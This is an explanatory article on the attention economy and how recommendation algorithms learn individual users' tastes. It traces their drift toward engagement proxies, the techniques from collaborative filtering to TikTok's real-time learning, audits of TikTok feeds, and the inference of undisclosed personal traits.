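# The attention economy: how recommendation algorithms adapted to individual users and drifted from their designers' goals

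## What is the attention economy, and where do recommendation algorithms fit in it?

The attention economy is the market in which services compete for people's limited time and attention, mostly to sell advertising. Newspapers and television stations competed in it long before the internet. Online services added the recommender system, an algorithm that chooses and orders items (videos, posts, products) for each user. For example, a recommender system picks the row of films that a streaming service suggests after a film ends. Amazon was the first to run a widely known recommender system on a large scale, in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted them only in the 2010s, according to an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Today these algorithms choose most of what people see on the largest social apps.

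### Scarce attention

The idea behind the attention economy is older than the web. In 1971 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, published an essay on organisations that receive more information than they can use. He compared the problem to his neighbours' pet rabbits, which multiplied and left little lettuce. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's blog post *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the essay's main passages.

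Simon concluded that most of the cost of information falls on the reader. He suggested that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. Those who did were alarmed by the answer but kept their subscriptions. Simon advised designers to build information systems that absorb more information than they emit. A good system for a manager reduces the time the manager spends receiving information.

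In *The Attention Economy and the Net*, Michael Goldhaber (1997) extended the argument to the internet. Goldhaber argued that economies organise themselves around what is scarce, and that online this is attention, because information is plentiful. Attention flows through the network in the opposite direction from information. In *The Attention Economy*, another version of the talk, Goldhaber added that attention easily brings in money, but money can't reliably buy attention. For example, nobody will listen closely to a reading of the phone book, however much they are paid. Goldhaber also expected money to matter less and less as attention replaced it. That forecast failed, and companies instead learned to gather attention in bulk and sell access to it.

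### Why longer visits pay

A simple sum shows the incentive. A free service that lives on advertising earns, from each user,

revenue = minutes spent × posts seen per minute × share of posts that are ads × price per ad.

Suppose a person scrolls past four posts a minute, one post in five is an ad, and advertisers pay the service half a cent for each ad shown. In half an hour a day, the person sees 120 posts, including 24 ads that earn the service 12 cents. In forty minutes, the person sees 32 ads, which earn it 16 cents. The extra ten minutes bring in 4 cents a day, or $14.60 a year, and with 100 million such users the service earns another $1.46 billion a year. A magazine with a fixed subscription price earns nothing more when a subscriber reads for an extra ten minutes, except perhaps through a better chance of renewal.

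Those figures are invented, but they are about the right size. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026). Meta (2026) counted 3.60 billion daily users across its apps in June 2026, so it earned roughly 19 cents in advertising per person per day. The growth in advertising revenue also fits the formula. Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier, and the average price per ad rose 14%. Multiplying 1.10 by 1.14 gives about 1.25, or 25% growth, which is close to the reported 26%.

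A company can also make more money by showing more ads per minute, but this risks driving users away. *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, contains unusually good evidence of how large that risk is. In that ruling, Judge James Boasberg rejected the US government's claim that Meta is a monopoly. Companies usually measure such effects with an A/B test, in which they make a change for a random group of users and compare them with a group that didn't get it. When Facebook removed all ads for a small group of users, they spent 7% more time on the platform, so users do dislike ads, but only mildly. In Europe, where regulators made Meta offer ad-free versions for €5.99 or €7.99 a month, fewer than one user in ten thousand subscribed.

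If removing every ad lengthens visits by only 7%, how long people stay must depend largely on the content between the ads, which the recommender system chooses. The services also compete with one another for users' time. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reported that representatives of Reddit, X, TikTok and Pinterest testified at the trial about how their products compete with Meta's for that time. When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States, the largest share of the freed time went to Facebook, followed by Instagram and YouTube, according to excerpts of the ruling in Lima-Strong's *Key Excerpts* (2025).

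### Three ways for a post to reach a person

Recommender systems matter more on some services than on others, depending on how posts reach people. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes three ways. Under subscription, people see what the accounts they follow publish. In a network, they also see what those accounts pass on, so a post can spread far beyond its author's own followers. With algorithmic selection, the service shows each person the posts it predicts they are most likely to respond to, out of all those available, even if no one they follow wrote or shared them.

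Real services mix the three, but over two decades the mixture has moved steadily from subscription towards algorithmic selection. Facebook and Twitter began in the 2000s without a button for resharing posts, so both worked by subscription. Resharing then turned them into networks, and Twitter remained an almost pure network until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. TikTok, which ByteDance launched that year and brought to the United States in 2018, made algorithmic selection the centre of the product. Its users spend more than 70% of their time on the For You page, where an algorithm selects from all the videos on the app by analysing each user's behaviour.

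Facebook and Instagram followed. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that by January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. On both apps, they spent most of their time watching videos, largely from strangers. Over the previous two years, the share of Instagram time spent on friends' content had fallen by more than a third, while the share spent on Reels, the app's short videos, had more than tripled.

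Boasberg attributes much of this change to algorithms, which can now search millions of videos for one that will interest a given person more than an update from an old schoolmate. But phones and mobile data also became good enough for video anywhere, and people's lists of friends became outdated. People also stopped posting in public and turned to private messages, so Meta's staff wrote of running out of friends' posts to show. TikTok then sped up the change. As a result, a large following is now less useful to the people who make posts, because each new post has to win its own audience.

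### The problem that ranking solved

Before services selected posts from strangers, they ranked posts from friends, and they had a good reason to. Instagram started in 2010 as a single stream of photographs with the newest on top. By early 2016 it had 400 million monthly users, who shared an average of 80 million photos a day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Instagram wants to change your news feed*. In March of that year the company announced, in Instagram's *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016), that people were missing on average 70% of their feeds. Mosseri (2021), in *Shedding More Light on How Instagram Works*, later added that the missed posts included almost half of those from people's close connections. (Adam Mosseri runs Instagram.)

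This is information overload in Simon's sense, and showing the newest posts first handles it poorly. Suppose a person follows accounts that publish 100 posts a day but has time to read only 30. If they open the app once, in the evening, they see the 30 most recent posts. A friend's wedding picture from the morning appears below a shop's third advertisement of the afternoon. This order favours accounts that post often and at busy hours, even though it looks neutral, and it ignores who matters to the reader.

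Instagram responded by keeping every post in the feed but reordering them by how likely the person was to be interested, their relationship with the poster, and how recent the post was. Kevin Systrom, then the chief executive, said the aim was to make sure that "the 30 percent you see is the best 30 percent possible", as Rao (2016) reported in *Fortune*. The 70% figure is the company's own, and a person who misses a post has not necessarily lost anything. But whatever the exact figure, when more posts arrive than anyone can read, some rule has to determine which ones go unread.

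### What "best" came to mean

A computer can't sort posts by "best" until someone defines "best" as a number. The quantity that a system is trained or tuned to raise or lower is its objective. A satnav has a simple one, driving time, which it tries to minimize. People want a feed to show them posts worth seeing, but designers can't measure that directly, so they need a proxy, a measurable quantity that they use in place of the real goal. Schools likewise use exam marks as a proxy for learning.

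Nearly all social platforms chose engagement as their proxy, meaning any score computed from a user's moment-to-moment actions, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares or time watched. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan explains that a company may want advertising revenue, contented users who come back next month, and perhaps even a healthier public debate, but it can't use those goals to choose which post to show someone, because there is no good way to trace such a small decision to its long-term result. It can measure engagement within seconds for every post in the feed.

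Most of it is implicit feedback, behaviour that a service records without asking the user anything. Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives deliberately. Instagram has used both. Mosseri listed the five actions that Instagram tried hardest to predict for the main feed in 2021: whether the person would spend a few seconds on a post, comment on it, like it, reshare it, or tap on the poster's profile photo. The more likely an action was, and the more weight Instagram gave it, the higher the post ranked. For explicit feedback, users could mark a recommendation "Not Interested", and the company surveyed people on whether they had found particular Reels entertaining or funny. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful, because everyone who scrolls produces it all the time, while few people give explicit feedback.

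Using behaviour to rank posts also creates a feedback loop, the cycle in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour trains the next recommendations. A café that moves its best-selling muffin next to the till will sell more of that muffin, and the sales figures will then appear to confirm the decision. Feeds have the same difficulty, since people pay more attention to whatever is near the top. A like for the first post in the feed reflects partly the person's taste and partly the position that the system gave it, and engineers have to separate the two. (The usual method for predicting taste in the first place, collaborative filtering, relies on the behaviour of people who acted similarly.)

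In March 2016, Instagram promised to show people the moments they would care about most. It extended the ranked feed to everyone in June, after testing it on some users. As evidence that the change had worked, the company said people were liking more photos, commenting more and taking a more active part in the community, in a statement quoted by Nieman Lab (2016). This evidence measured what people did, not what they cared about. The two surely overlap, but people can react to posts they don't value or value posts without reacting to them.

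Simon's ideal system saves its user time. By that standard, a feed that showed a person the ten posts worth seeing that day and then stopped would be close to perfect, but by the calculation above it would cost an advertising-funded company a good deal of money. This doesn't mean users are worse off with the feeds they have. Boasberg, in the passages that Lima-Strong reproduced, found it "impossible to believe" that consumers would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of a decade earlier. But people can prefer the new version of an app and still spend more time on it than they meant to.

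Recommendation systems were meant to help people find what they value, but they came to serve other ends. This drift may have been entirely accidental, with engineers choosing a reasonable stand-in for value and being surprised by the results. The companies may instead have wanted longer visits from the start and accepted the consequences. Or the drift may have begun unintentionally and continued after people inside the companies noticed it, because it was profitable.

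## How does an algorithm learn one person's taste?

The engineers who build a recommender system choose what it should predict and which records it can use. The system itself works out each person's taste from those records, mostly by comparing people with one another. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan explains that most large platforms predict a person's reaction to a post from the way similar people reacted to similar posts. Over thirty years, engineers have repeatedly changed how they measure similarity, and each change let them learn more about a person with less effort from that person.

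### Readers who agreed before

By 1994 Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion boards, had more than 8,000 newsgroups and took in about 100 megabytes of text a day, more than anyone could keep up with. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described a system in which readers rated each article from 1 to 5, and a server then predicted how they would rate articles they hadn't opened. This method, called collaborative filtering, assumes that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again.

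The server compares each pair of readers on the articles both have rated and gives the pair a number between −1 and 1. Two readers whose ratings rise and fall together get 1, two who always disagree get −1, and two with no pattern get 0. To predict a reader's rating of an article, the server starts from that reader's average and adjusts it up or down according to what other readers thought of the article, weighting each opinion by the pair's number.

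In the paper's example, Ken hasn't read an article that Meg rated highly and Lee rated poorly. Ken has always agreed with Meg and usually disagreed with Lee, so both ratings raise his predicted score. Nan, who has partly agreed with Lee in the past, gets a lower prediction of 3.75 for the same article.

The server needs no information about the articles' content, so the method works just as well for films or jokes. But it depends on people making the effort to rate things, and each reader is better off waiting for others to do it. Four testers at the University of Minnesota gave up on a busy film newsgroup because none of them would read even a quarter of its articles. New users also had to rate articles for a while before the predictions became useful, which engineers call the cold start problem.

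GroupLens also recorded how many seconds each reader spent on an article. The servers didn't use this information, but Resnick and colleagues suggested that it might improve the predictions.

### Lists of similar products

Amazon compared products rather than customers, because comparing every customer with every other gets slow when a shop has millions of them. Linden, Smith and York called this method item-to-item collaborative filtering in *Amazon.com Recommendations*. For each product, the shop prepares in advance a list of other products that the same customers tend to buy. If 30% of the people who bought a certain tent also bought a certain stove, compared with only 1% of all customers, the stove goes near the top of the tent's list. When a customer arrives, the system merges the lists for whatever that person has bought or viewed.

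The algorithm does the slow computation before anyone visits. Linden and colleagues pointed out that the work left to do while the customer waits doesn't grow with the number of customers or the size of the catalogue. The result is also easy to explain to the customer as "people who bought this also bought that."

However, these lists can only link products that some of the same people bought. If two people love slow Scandinavian crime dramas but have never watched the same one, a neighbour method finds nothing in common between them. To connect them, a system needs a way to represent the kind of show they both like.

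### Traits that nobody named

In 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings from half a million users and offered a million dollars for the most accurate way to predict ratings. A table with a row for every user and a column for each of the roughly 18,000 titles Netflix had at the time would have had about 9 billion cells, and the ratings filled only about 1% of them. The contestants had to predict the missing ratings.

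Matrix factorisation came to dominate the contest. This technique gives each user and each film a short list of numbers, usually 20 to 100 of them (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009, *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*). Each number in a film's list measures how much of some trait the film has, and the matching number in a user's list measures how much that user likes the trait. To predict a user's rating of a film, the system multiplies each pair of matching numbers and adds up the results.

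Here is an illustrative example with two traits, and with videos in place of films. A score of 1 means that the user watches the video and 0 means that they swipe it away. The user's numbers are (1.0, 0.2) and the video's are (0.9, 0.1), so

predicted score = (1.0 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.92.

The system shows the video, and the user swipes it away. The observed value is 0, so the error is 0 − 0.92 = −0.92. The system then corrects each of the user's numbers by this rule:

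new number = old number + learning rate × error × the video's number for that trait.

The learning rate controls how much a single event counts. If it is 0.1, the user's numbers become

- trait 1: 1.0 + 0.1 × (−0.92) × 0.9 ≈ 0.917
- trait 2: 0.2 + 0.1 × (−0.92) × 0.1 ≈ 0.191

The first number falls much further because the video had a lot of the first trait. If the system scored the same video again, its score would drop from 0.92 to 0.84. A video with the opposite mix of traits, (0.1, 0.9), would only drop from 0.28 to 0.26. It is sensible that one swipe changes little, since the user may have swiped for an unrelated reason, such as a phone call. But ten swipes in a row on videos like the first would lower that video's score from 0.92 to 0.39.

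The full method corrects the video's numbers in the same way, so one person's swipe slightly changes the predictions for everybody else. It also pulls all the numbers a little towards zero, which prevents extreme predictions for someone who has rated only three films.

Engineers choose how many traits there are, but not what each one represents. The numbers typically start out random, and the system goes through the ratings repeatedly, correcting the numbers as above. The traits end up as whatever makes the errors small. Koren and colleagues could recognise the two most important traits in the Netflix data. One ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious dramas with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to formulaic Hollywood ones. The researchers added these descriptions afterwards, and some traits have no description that makes sense to a person.

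Much of a rating has nothing to do with the viewer's particular taste. Koren and colleagues give the example of predicting how Joe, a critical viewer, would rate *Titanic*. The average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above average, and Joe rates films 0.3 stars lower than most people do, so the estimate is 3.9 stars before accounting for the kinds of film Joe likes. To improve accuracy, the team's winning entries combined more than 100 sets of predictions.

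### Learning without ratings

The Netflix contest used explicit feedback in the form of star ratings. In 2008 Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, adapted matrix factorisation to implicit feedback while building a recommender for television shows. They had only viewing records, which are harder to interpret than ratings. A television may be on while the viewer is asleep, or someone may watch a show because it came on after the previous one. A person may also watch their favourite film once but watch a series they only quite like every week, so more hours don't necessarily mean more liking.

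Their solution was to record two things separately. The first is a guess about preference, which is 1 if the person watched any of the show and 0 if they didn't. The second is how confident the system should be in that guess:

confidence = 1 + 40 × number of times watched.

They found that 40 worked well. If someone watched 70% of a show, the confidence is 29, and if they watched it twice, it is 81. If they never watched it, the guess is 0 and the confidence is only 1. In training, a wrong prediction about the show that they watched twice therefore counts 81 times as heavily as an equally wrong prediction about a show they never opened. More viewing makes the system surer that the person likes the show, but doesn't raise its estimate of how much they like it. (YouTube's later watch-time objective did treat more minutes as better.)

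Hu and colleagues had to give the zeros so little weight because they had no reliable evidence of dislike. A person who never watched a show might dislike it or never have heard of it.

### Embeddings

Matrix factorisation worked for a catalogue of 18,000 titles but was far too slow for billions of posts, with new ones arriving every second. Narayanan suggests that this may be one reason why social media companies adopted recommender systems so late. When they did, many used neural networks to learn embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a user or an item, learned so that similar ones lie close together. The pairs in the example above are embeddings, but real ones have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

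A neural network can also take in information that a table of ratings leaves out, such as the time of day, the user's phone, or the video they just watched. This helps with the cold start problem, when a new video has no viewers or a new user has no history. The system begins with the video's title and description or the user's language and location, then relies more on behaviour as records build up. By then the user's embedding may also reflect things they never disclosed.

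Even a fast model can't score every item on a large platform. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck explain in *Agentic AI* (2026) that by the 2010s the largest platforms had hundreds of millions of items, so they split the job into two stages. A quick, rough search first picks out candidates, typically a few hundred according to Narayanan, and a slower, more accurate model then ranks them.

### Trying something new

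All of these methods predict from the past, and a system that always shows the video with the highest predicted score can get stuck. If it has never shown someone a chess video, it has no evidence that they like chess, so it never shows them one. Recommender systems therefore need exploration, which means showing items whose appeal to the user is uncertain to learn from the reaction. Many of these items will appeal to the user less than the one with the highest predicted score would have.

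Algorithms that balance testing new options against repeating the best one so far are called bandits, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds has to decide when to stop testing them and stick with the best one so far. The crudest solution is to choose at random one time in ten. A better one, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each option's score, and the bonus is larger when the system has less evidence about that option. The standard bonus is √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of tries so far and n is the number of tries of that option.

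Suppose that a system has shown someone 100 cooking videos, of which they finished 60, and 4 chess videos, of which they finished 2. On the averages alone, cooking wins by 0.60 to 0.50. With the bonus, cooking scores 0.90 and chess scores 2.02, so the system shows more chess. If the person goes on to finish only 16 of 40 chess videos, the chess score drops to just under 0.90 while cooking stands at 0.91, and the system goes back to cooking. (These figures are illustrative too, and commercial systems have to choose among far more than two options.)

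Narayanan singles out TikTok for its emphasis on exploration. The best evidence on how much it explores comes from records that users requested from TikTok under European data protection law and gave to researchers. These records, first collected for *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), include how long each person spent on each video. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues analysed the first 1,000 recorded videos for each of 220 of these users. They counted a video as personalised if, for example, it shared a hashtag with something the person had recently liked or watched to the end. A little over half the videos met this test, but about 20% did so by chance in randomly shuffled feeds. The researchers therefore estimated that between 30% and 50% of the videos were personalised,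 and classed the rest as exploration.

That probably overstates the exploration, because two videos can be close together in an embedding without sharing a hashtag or a creator, and the test would miss the connection. Still, the share stayed roughly constant after the first hundred videos, so TikTok doesn't seem to stop experimenting once it has learned some of what a person likes.

### One video at a time

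TikTok fills the screen with a single video, and the user keeps watching or swipes to the next one. On a page of twenty thumbnails, the nineteen that a person doesn't click may be ones they disliked or ones they never noticed. On TikTok the person has certainly been shown the video, and the app records how many seconds they watched. Each swipe therefore helps the system learn from behaviour by supplying the evidence of dislike that Hu and colleagues lacked. TikTok advises people who want a better feed to "simply use and enjoy the app".

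ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has published a description of a system that can use such signals almost at once. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, start from the observation that a person's interests can change from one minute to the next. Many recommender systems learn from stored data in batches. Monolith keeps learning while people use it:

1. The system records each action, such as a click or a like, and matches it with the data that it used to make the recommendation.
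2. It uses the matched record as a training example and corrects the embeddings involved.
3. About once a minute, it copies the embeddings that have changed to the computers that serve recommendations.

The last step is feasible because only a small part of the model changes each minute. If 100,000 embeddings change, the system sends about 400 megabytes, whereas the whole model is several terabytes. The rest of the neural network changes slowly, so sending it once a day is enough.

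Monolith also gives each user and each item its own embedding. Many companies save memory by letting some users share an embedding, so one user's activity affects another's recommendations. Liu and colleagues found that this sharing made predictions worse. They save memory instead by deleting embeddings that go unused for a set time and not creating any for items that rarely appear. Their production model has separate parts for predicting different kinds of behaviour.

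The paper describes Monolith running in BytePlus Recommend, a ByteDance product for other businesses, and doesn't name TikTok. It is good evidence of what ByteDance can build, but only indirect evidence of how TikTok's For You page works.

### What audits of TikTok have found

Outsiders can test TikTok's For You page with automated accounts programmed to favor particular topics. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran accounts that rewatched and liked every video on their assigned topic and followed its creator. On average, TikTok began to show the gaming accounts noticeably more gaming videos after 66 videos, and the food accounts more food videos after 140. The median user watches about 90 videos a day, according to research cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), so this is a day or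 two of ordinary use. Over the whole experiment, gaming videos made up 67% of the gaming accounts' feeds, and food videos made up 52% of the food accounts' feeds.

Other accounts reacted to gaming and food in the same way, but their feeds were 49% gaming and 18% food. So a feed can be lopsided even when a person's interests are balanced, although part of the gap may reflect how many videos of each kind there are. Baumann and colleagues also found that the more a feed filled up with the chosen topic, the fewer new hashtags appeared in it.

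Most people give TikTok fewer signals than those accounts did. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested subtler behaviour in the mobile app. Its accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos on the For You page, watching the ones on the topic and skipping the others, without liking any videos or following anyone. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. In accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% and the other two topics 1.5% each. The search may have helped, but in preliminary tests for *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), watching 25 videos in one day was also enough to build a usable profile.

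Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to copy an account's viewing history into new accounts, so they could treat accounts with identical histories differently. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested", about as little as for an account with no history. So TikTok responds to skipping, but it responds more strongly to the "Not Interested" button, which most people rarely see because it appears only when they open the share menu or hold a finger on the video.

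In the full experiment, the button worked better than skipping in 10 of 15 runs and no better in the other five. Some accounts that had been skipping a topic then started watching it again. The topic returned to the feed in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five sports betting runs. The researchers call this a relapse. A feed that follows behaviour should respond when someone starts watching again, but a person trying to give up betting may well not want it to.

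Studies disagree about which signal matters most. Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that likes and follows do, because the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for the quarter with the least personalised feeds. But their test counted a video as personalised partly because it resembled something the user had liked, so the feeds of people who liked more videos would have seemed more personalised whatever TikTok did.

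Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier experiments with automated accounts and found that watching was now the strongest signal, ahead of following. But when they requested the accounts' records, most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because TikTok doesn't register them properly on its website, where the experiment ran. Neither result establishes how the signals rank, but Kaplan's accounts do show that the algorithm can learn a person's taste without likes or follows.

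Mosnar and colleagues also warn that audits go out of date quickly. In the earlier experiments, two accounts that behaved identically got feeds that were 35% alike by hashtag. By early 2025 this had fallen to 10%. Personalisation has also spread beyond the videos. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found that accounts with different political leanings see much the same comments, but in a different order.

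### How good are the predictions?

These systems have a lot of data to learn from. Narayanan estimated in 2023 that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok leaves over half a million records in four years, assuming that videos average 20 seconds and half are skipped. That is a heavy user, and someone who saw 90 videos a day would leave about 130,000 records over the same period.

Despite all that data, the success rate looks poor. Narayanan reported that people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Narayanan's explanation is that people aren't very predictable, and that they don't mind misses when they can quickly scroll to the next post.

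Predictions can be accurate even when engagement is low, though. Most people like or comment on very few posts, even ones they enjoy. If a system predicts a 1% chance that someone will comment on each of a hundred posts, and they comment on one, its predictions were accurate. A feed also needs to put posts in the right order. Engineers often measure this by pairing an item that a user clicked with one they didn't, and checking how often the system scored the clicked one higher. Random guessing gets 50%. On a public set of advertising data, Liu and colleagues got 79.8% with a model that updated every half hour, and 79.4% with one that didn't update. Both results are far better than chance, but the models still put about one pair in five in the wrong order. Across millions of users, that advantage over chance is enough to find an audience for an obscure video.

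Newer recommender systems borrow from language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. A generative recommender treats a person's history as the text and each video as a word, and predicts what comes next. This makes it easier to use the order in which people watched videos. Some versions also build each video's code from its content, so a new upload has a code similar to those of related videos before anyone has seen it.

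Language models can also name topics, which matrix factorisation can't. When Kaplan and colleagues gave an old version of ChatGPT the text that accompanied each video, its labels matched those of human raters at least 94% of the time on whether the video was about cooking, fitness or sports betting. With labels like these, a service could let people ask in plain words for less of a topic. But generative recommenders still learn mainly from what people watched and skipped, so they can mistake a video left playing to a sleeping viewer for one the viewer liked, as the television recommender of 2008 did.

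## What did these systems learn about people that nobody asked them to learn?

A recommender system can pick up facts about people that they never disclosed and that its designers never thought to include. If a trait affects what people watch, the numbers the system learns for each user come to reflect it, because that makes the predictions more accurate. Narayanan notes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an algorithm can infer age, gender and race in this way as a side effect of looking for patterns.

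Take insomnia. Suppose that one person in eleven sleeps badly, and that bad sleepers are 1.3 times as likely as other people to finish certain videos, such as recordings of rain. One finished video is almost worthless as evidence, but the clues multiply. Ten of them raise the odds by a factor of 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, which takes the chance that this person sleeps badly from 9% to 58%. Twenty take it to 95%. (The figures are invented, and real clues overlap, so it would take more of them.)

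The system never calculates this chance and has no label for insomnia, but it ends up with similar numbers for people who sleep badly. So a company can't keep a trait out of its system just by not asking about it.

### The Netflix thumbnails

In October 2018, Netflix users shared screenshots of thumbnail images that seemed to match the viewer's race. Axios's *The pitfalls of online personalization* (2018) described one for the film *Like Father* that showed two Black supporting actors, although the film's stars, Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer, are white. Quartz's *Why are black Netflix viewers seeing ads showing minor black characters* described similar images for two other titles with mostly white casts. A white user who looked up those two titles saw mostly white cast members in the thumbnails.

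Netflix replied that it doesn't ask members for their race, gender or ethnicity and personalises using only their viewing history. The complaint and the reply can both be true. If members who had watched many films with Black leads clicked more often on the picture of the Black actors, the system would learn to show that picture to other members with similar histories. Many of those members would be Black, so the result would look like targeting by race.

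This explanation is plausible, but the screenshots can't confirm it, because users posted the pictures that struck them and nobody counted the rest. In *Under the Cover of Blackness*, Gershon (2026) took a more systematic approach, creating Netflix profiles with very different viewing histories. The profiles received different patterns of racial imagery, including different colours and facial expressions. This was only an exploratory pilot study, but it supports the idea that viewing history alone can produce such differences.

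### What Facebook likes give away

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the best-known measurement of how much people's behaviour reveals about them. More than 58,000 volunteers gave the researchers their Facebook likes, demographic details and psychological test results. The researchers compressed each person's likes into a shorter list of numbers, much as matrix factorisation does, and used regression to predict the person's traits from that list.

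The model told Black Americans from white Americans in 95% of cases, gay men from straight men in 88%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. These percentages come from the same kind of pairing test that engineers use for clicks. Given one gay man and one straight man, for example, the model gave the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. It also predicted religion, drug use and whether a person's parents had separated, with varying success.

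Personality was harder to predict. The predictions correlated with people's scores on a personality test at between 0.29 and 0.43, according to *Toward Psychoinformatics*. A correlation of 0.40 means that likes account for 16% of the variation in scores between people. Later work hasn't improved much on this. A meta-analysis described in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 for the five main personality traits. But personality tests are imperfect too, and for openness to experience, Kosinski and colleagues predicted people's scores almost as accurately from likes as from an earlier score on the same test.

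The study shows that likes can be used to predict personal traits, but it doesn't show that Facebook's feed used them this way. Kosinski's team trained its model on the volunteers' answers, which a recommender system usually doesn't have. Such a system learns a trait only to the extent that the trait helps predict clicks or viewing.

### Adverts that disgust people

Some weaknesses are so common that a system can exploit them without learning anything about the individual. For years, websites have carried adverts with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus. Narayanan thinks these almost certainly come from algorithms that maximise clicks, and from advertisers who have learned to take advantage of this, rather than from malice.

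Hardly anyone clicks on any advert, so a few extra clicks make a big difference. Suppose that 5 people in 10,000 click on an ordinary advert and 10 in 10,000 click on the infected toenail, perhaps out of morbid curiosity. The system registers the toenail as twice as good. Thousands of others may have winced and looked away, but they left no record that the system counts. Nobody had to tell it that disgust attracts attention. (These click rates are invented, and Narayanan offers the explanation as a likely one, without measurements.)

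### The account that lingered on sad videos

In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* tested whether TikTok could infer a person's interests from viewing alone. Its reporters set up more than 100 automated accounts and gave each one interests that they did not disclose to TikTok, according to 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok’s Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*. The accounts showed an interest only by pausing on related videos or rewatching them. The newspaper concluded that TikTok needed only this signal, according to a summary by IRE (2021), an association of investigative journalists.

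The reporters programmed one account, kentucky_96, to be interested in sadness and depression. 9to5Mac reproduced the newspaper's description of what happened. At the 15th video, less than three minutes in, the account came across a sad clip about losing people and watched it twice. TikTok showed it another sad video 23 videos later. The account then watched videos about heartbreak and emotional pain, and after about 80 videos TikTok began to recommend more about relationships. The account skipped most of those but lingered on ones about depression and anxiety. From the 224th video on, after 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of the videos TikTok showed the account were about sadness or depression.

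TikTok objected, fairly, that the accounts didn't behave like real users. Kentucky_96 was following a rule, not feeling sad, and it never got bored, laughed or was interrupted by a friend. The test shows what TikTok did in 2021 with an account that lingered on sad videos almost every time, but not how many depressed people behave like that or how they would feel afterwards.

When Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier TikTok audits in 2025, they found that measuring personalisation differently or choosing slightly different topics could lead to completely different conclusions.

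### Mental health videos since then

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) tested whether TikTok treats a person looking for help differently from a person expressing distress. The experiment ran 30 new accounts for a week in January 2026 and collected 8,727 recommended videos. Half the accounts began with searches such as "depression help", and half with searches such as "I feel depressed and lonely". Then some accounts watched mental health videos for an extra 25 seconds, some skipped them and watched everything else for longer, and some watched every video for about seven seconds.

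The share of mental health videos in an account's feed depended far more on what the account watched than on what it had searched for. These videos made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that watched them, 11–13% for those that skipped them and 16–20% for those that treated all videos alike. But among the accounts that kept watching, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those whose searches had expressed distress got the reverse. Both groups kept getting some potentially harmful videos, including ones about suicide and self-harm.

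Jamie and colleagues' experiment can't establish that a single search has a lasting effect, because every account started with a mental health search. They conclude that it does, since even the accounts that skipped these videos kept getting them. But an account that had never searched might also have got 11%, especially as the researchers counted any video about coping or psychological well-being. The language model they used to label the videos was also only moderately accurate at recognising harmful ones.

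Real viewing histories avoid the problem of artificial behaviour. *The Washington Post* collected them from nearly 900 American TikTok users and analysed their 14.8 million videos (also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?*, 2025). For each video, the reporters compared the number of videos on a topic among the previous 50 the person had seen with the number among the next 50. They averaged the change separately for videos that people watched almost to the end and videos that they skipped. If a full viewing adds 0.22 videos on a topic and a skip removes 0.10, for example, it takes 2.2 skips to undo one viewing. The reporters found that ratio for mental health, and a ratio of 1.3 for both cats and politics.

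TikTok said the method doesn't reflect how its system works. The next 50 videos do depend on everything a person does, not just on one viewing. Someone who finishes a video about anxiety may want several more. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the newspaper on a parallel project, suggested that the topic may persist in people's feeds because they only want it sometimes. A person who skips a mental health video on Monday may watch one on Tuesday, so a system that predicts viewing has some reason to keep recommending the topic.

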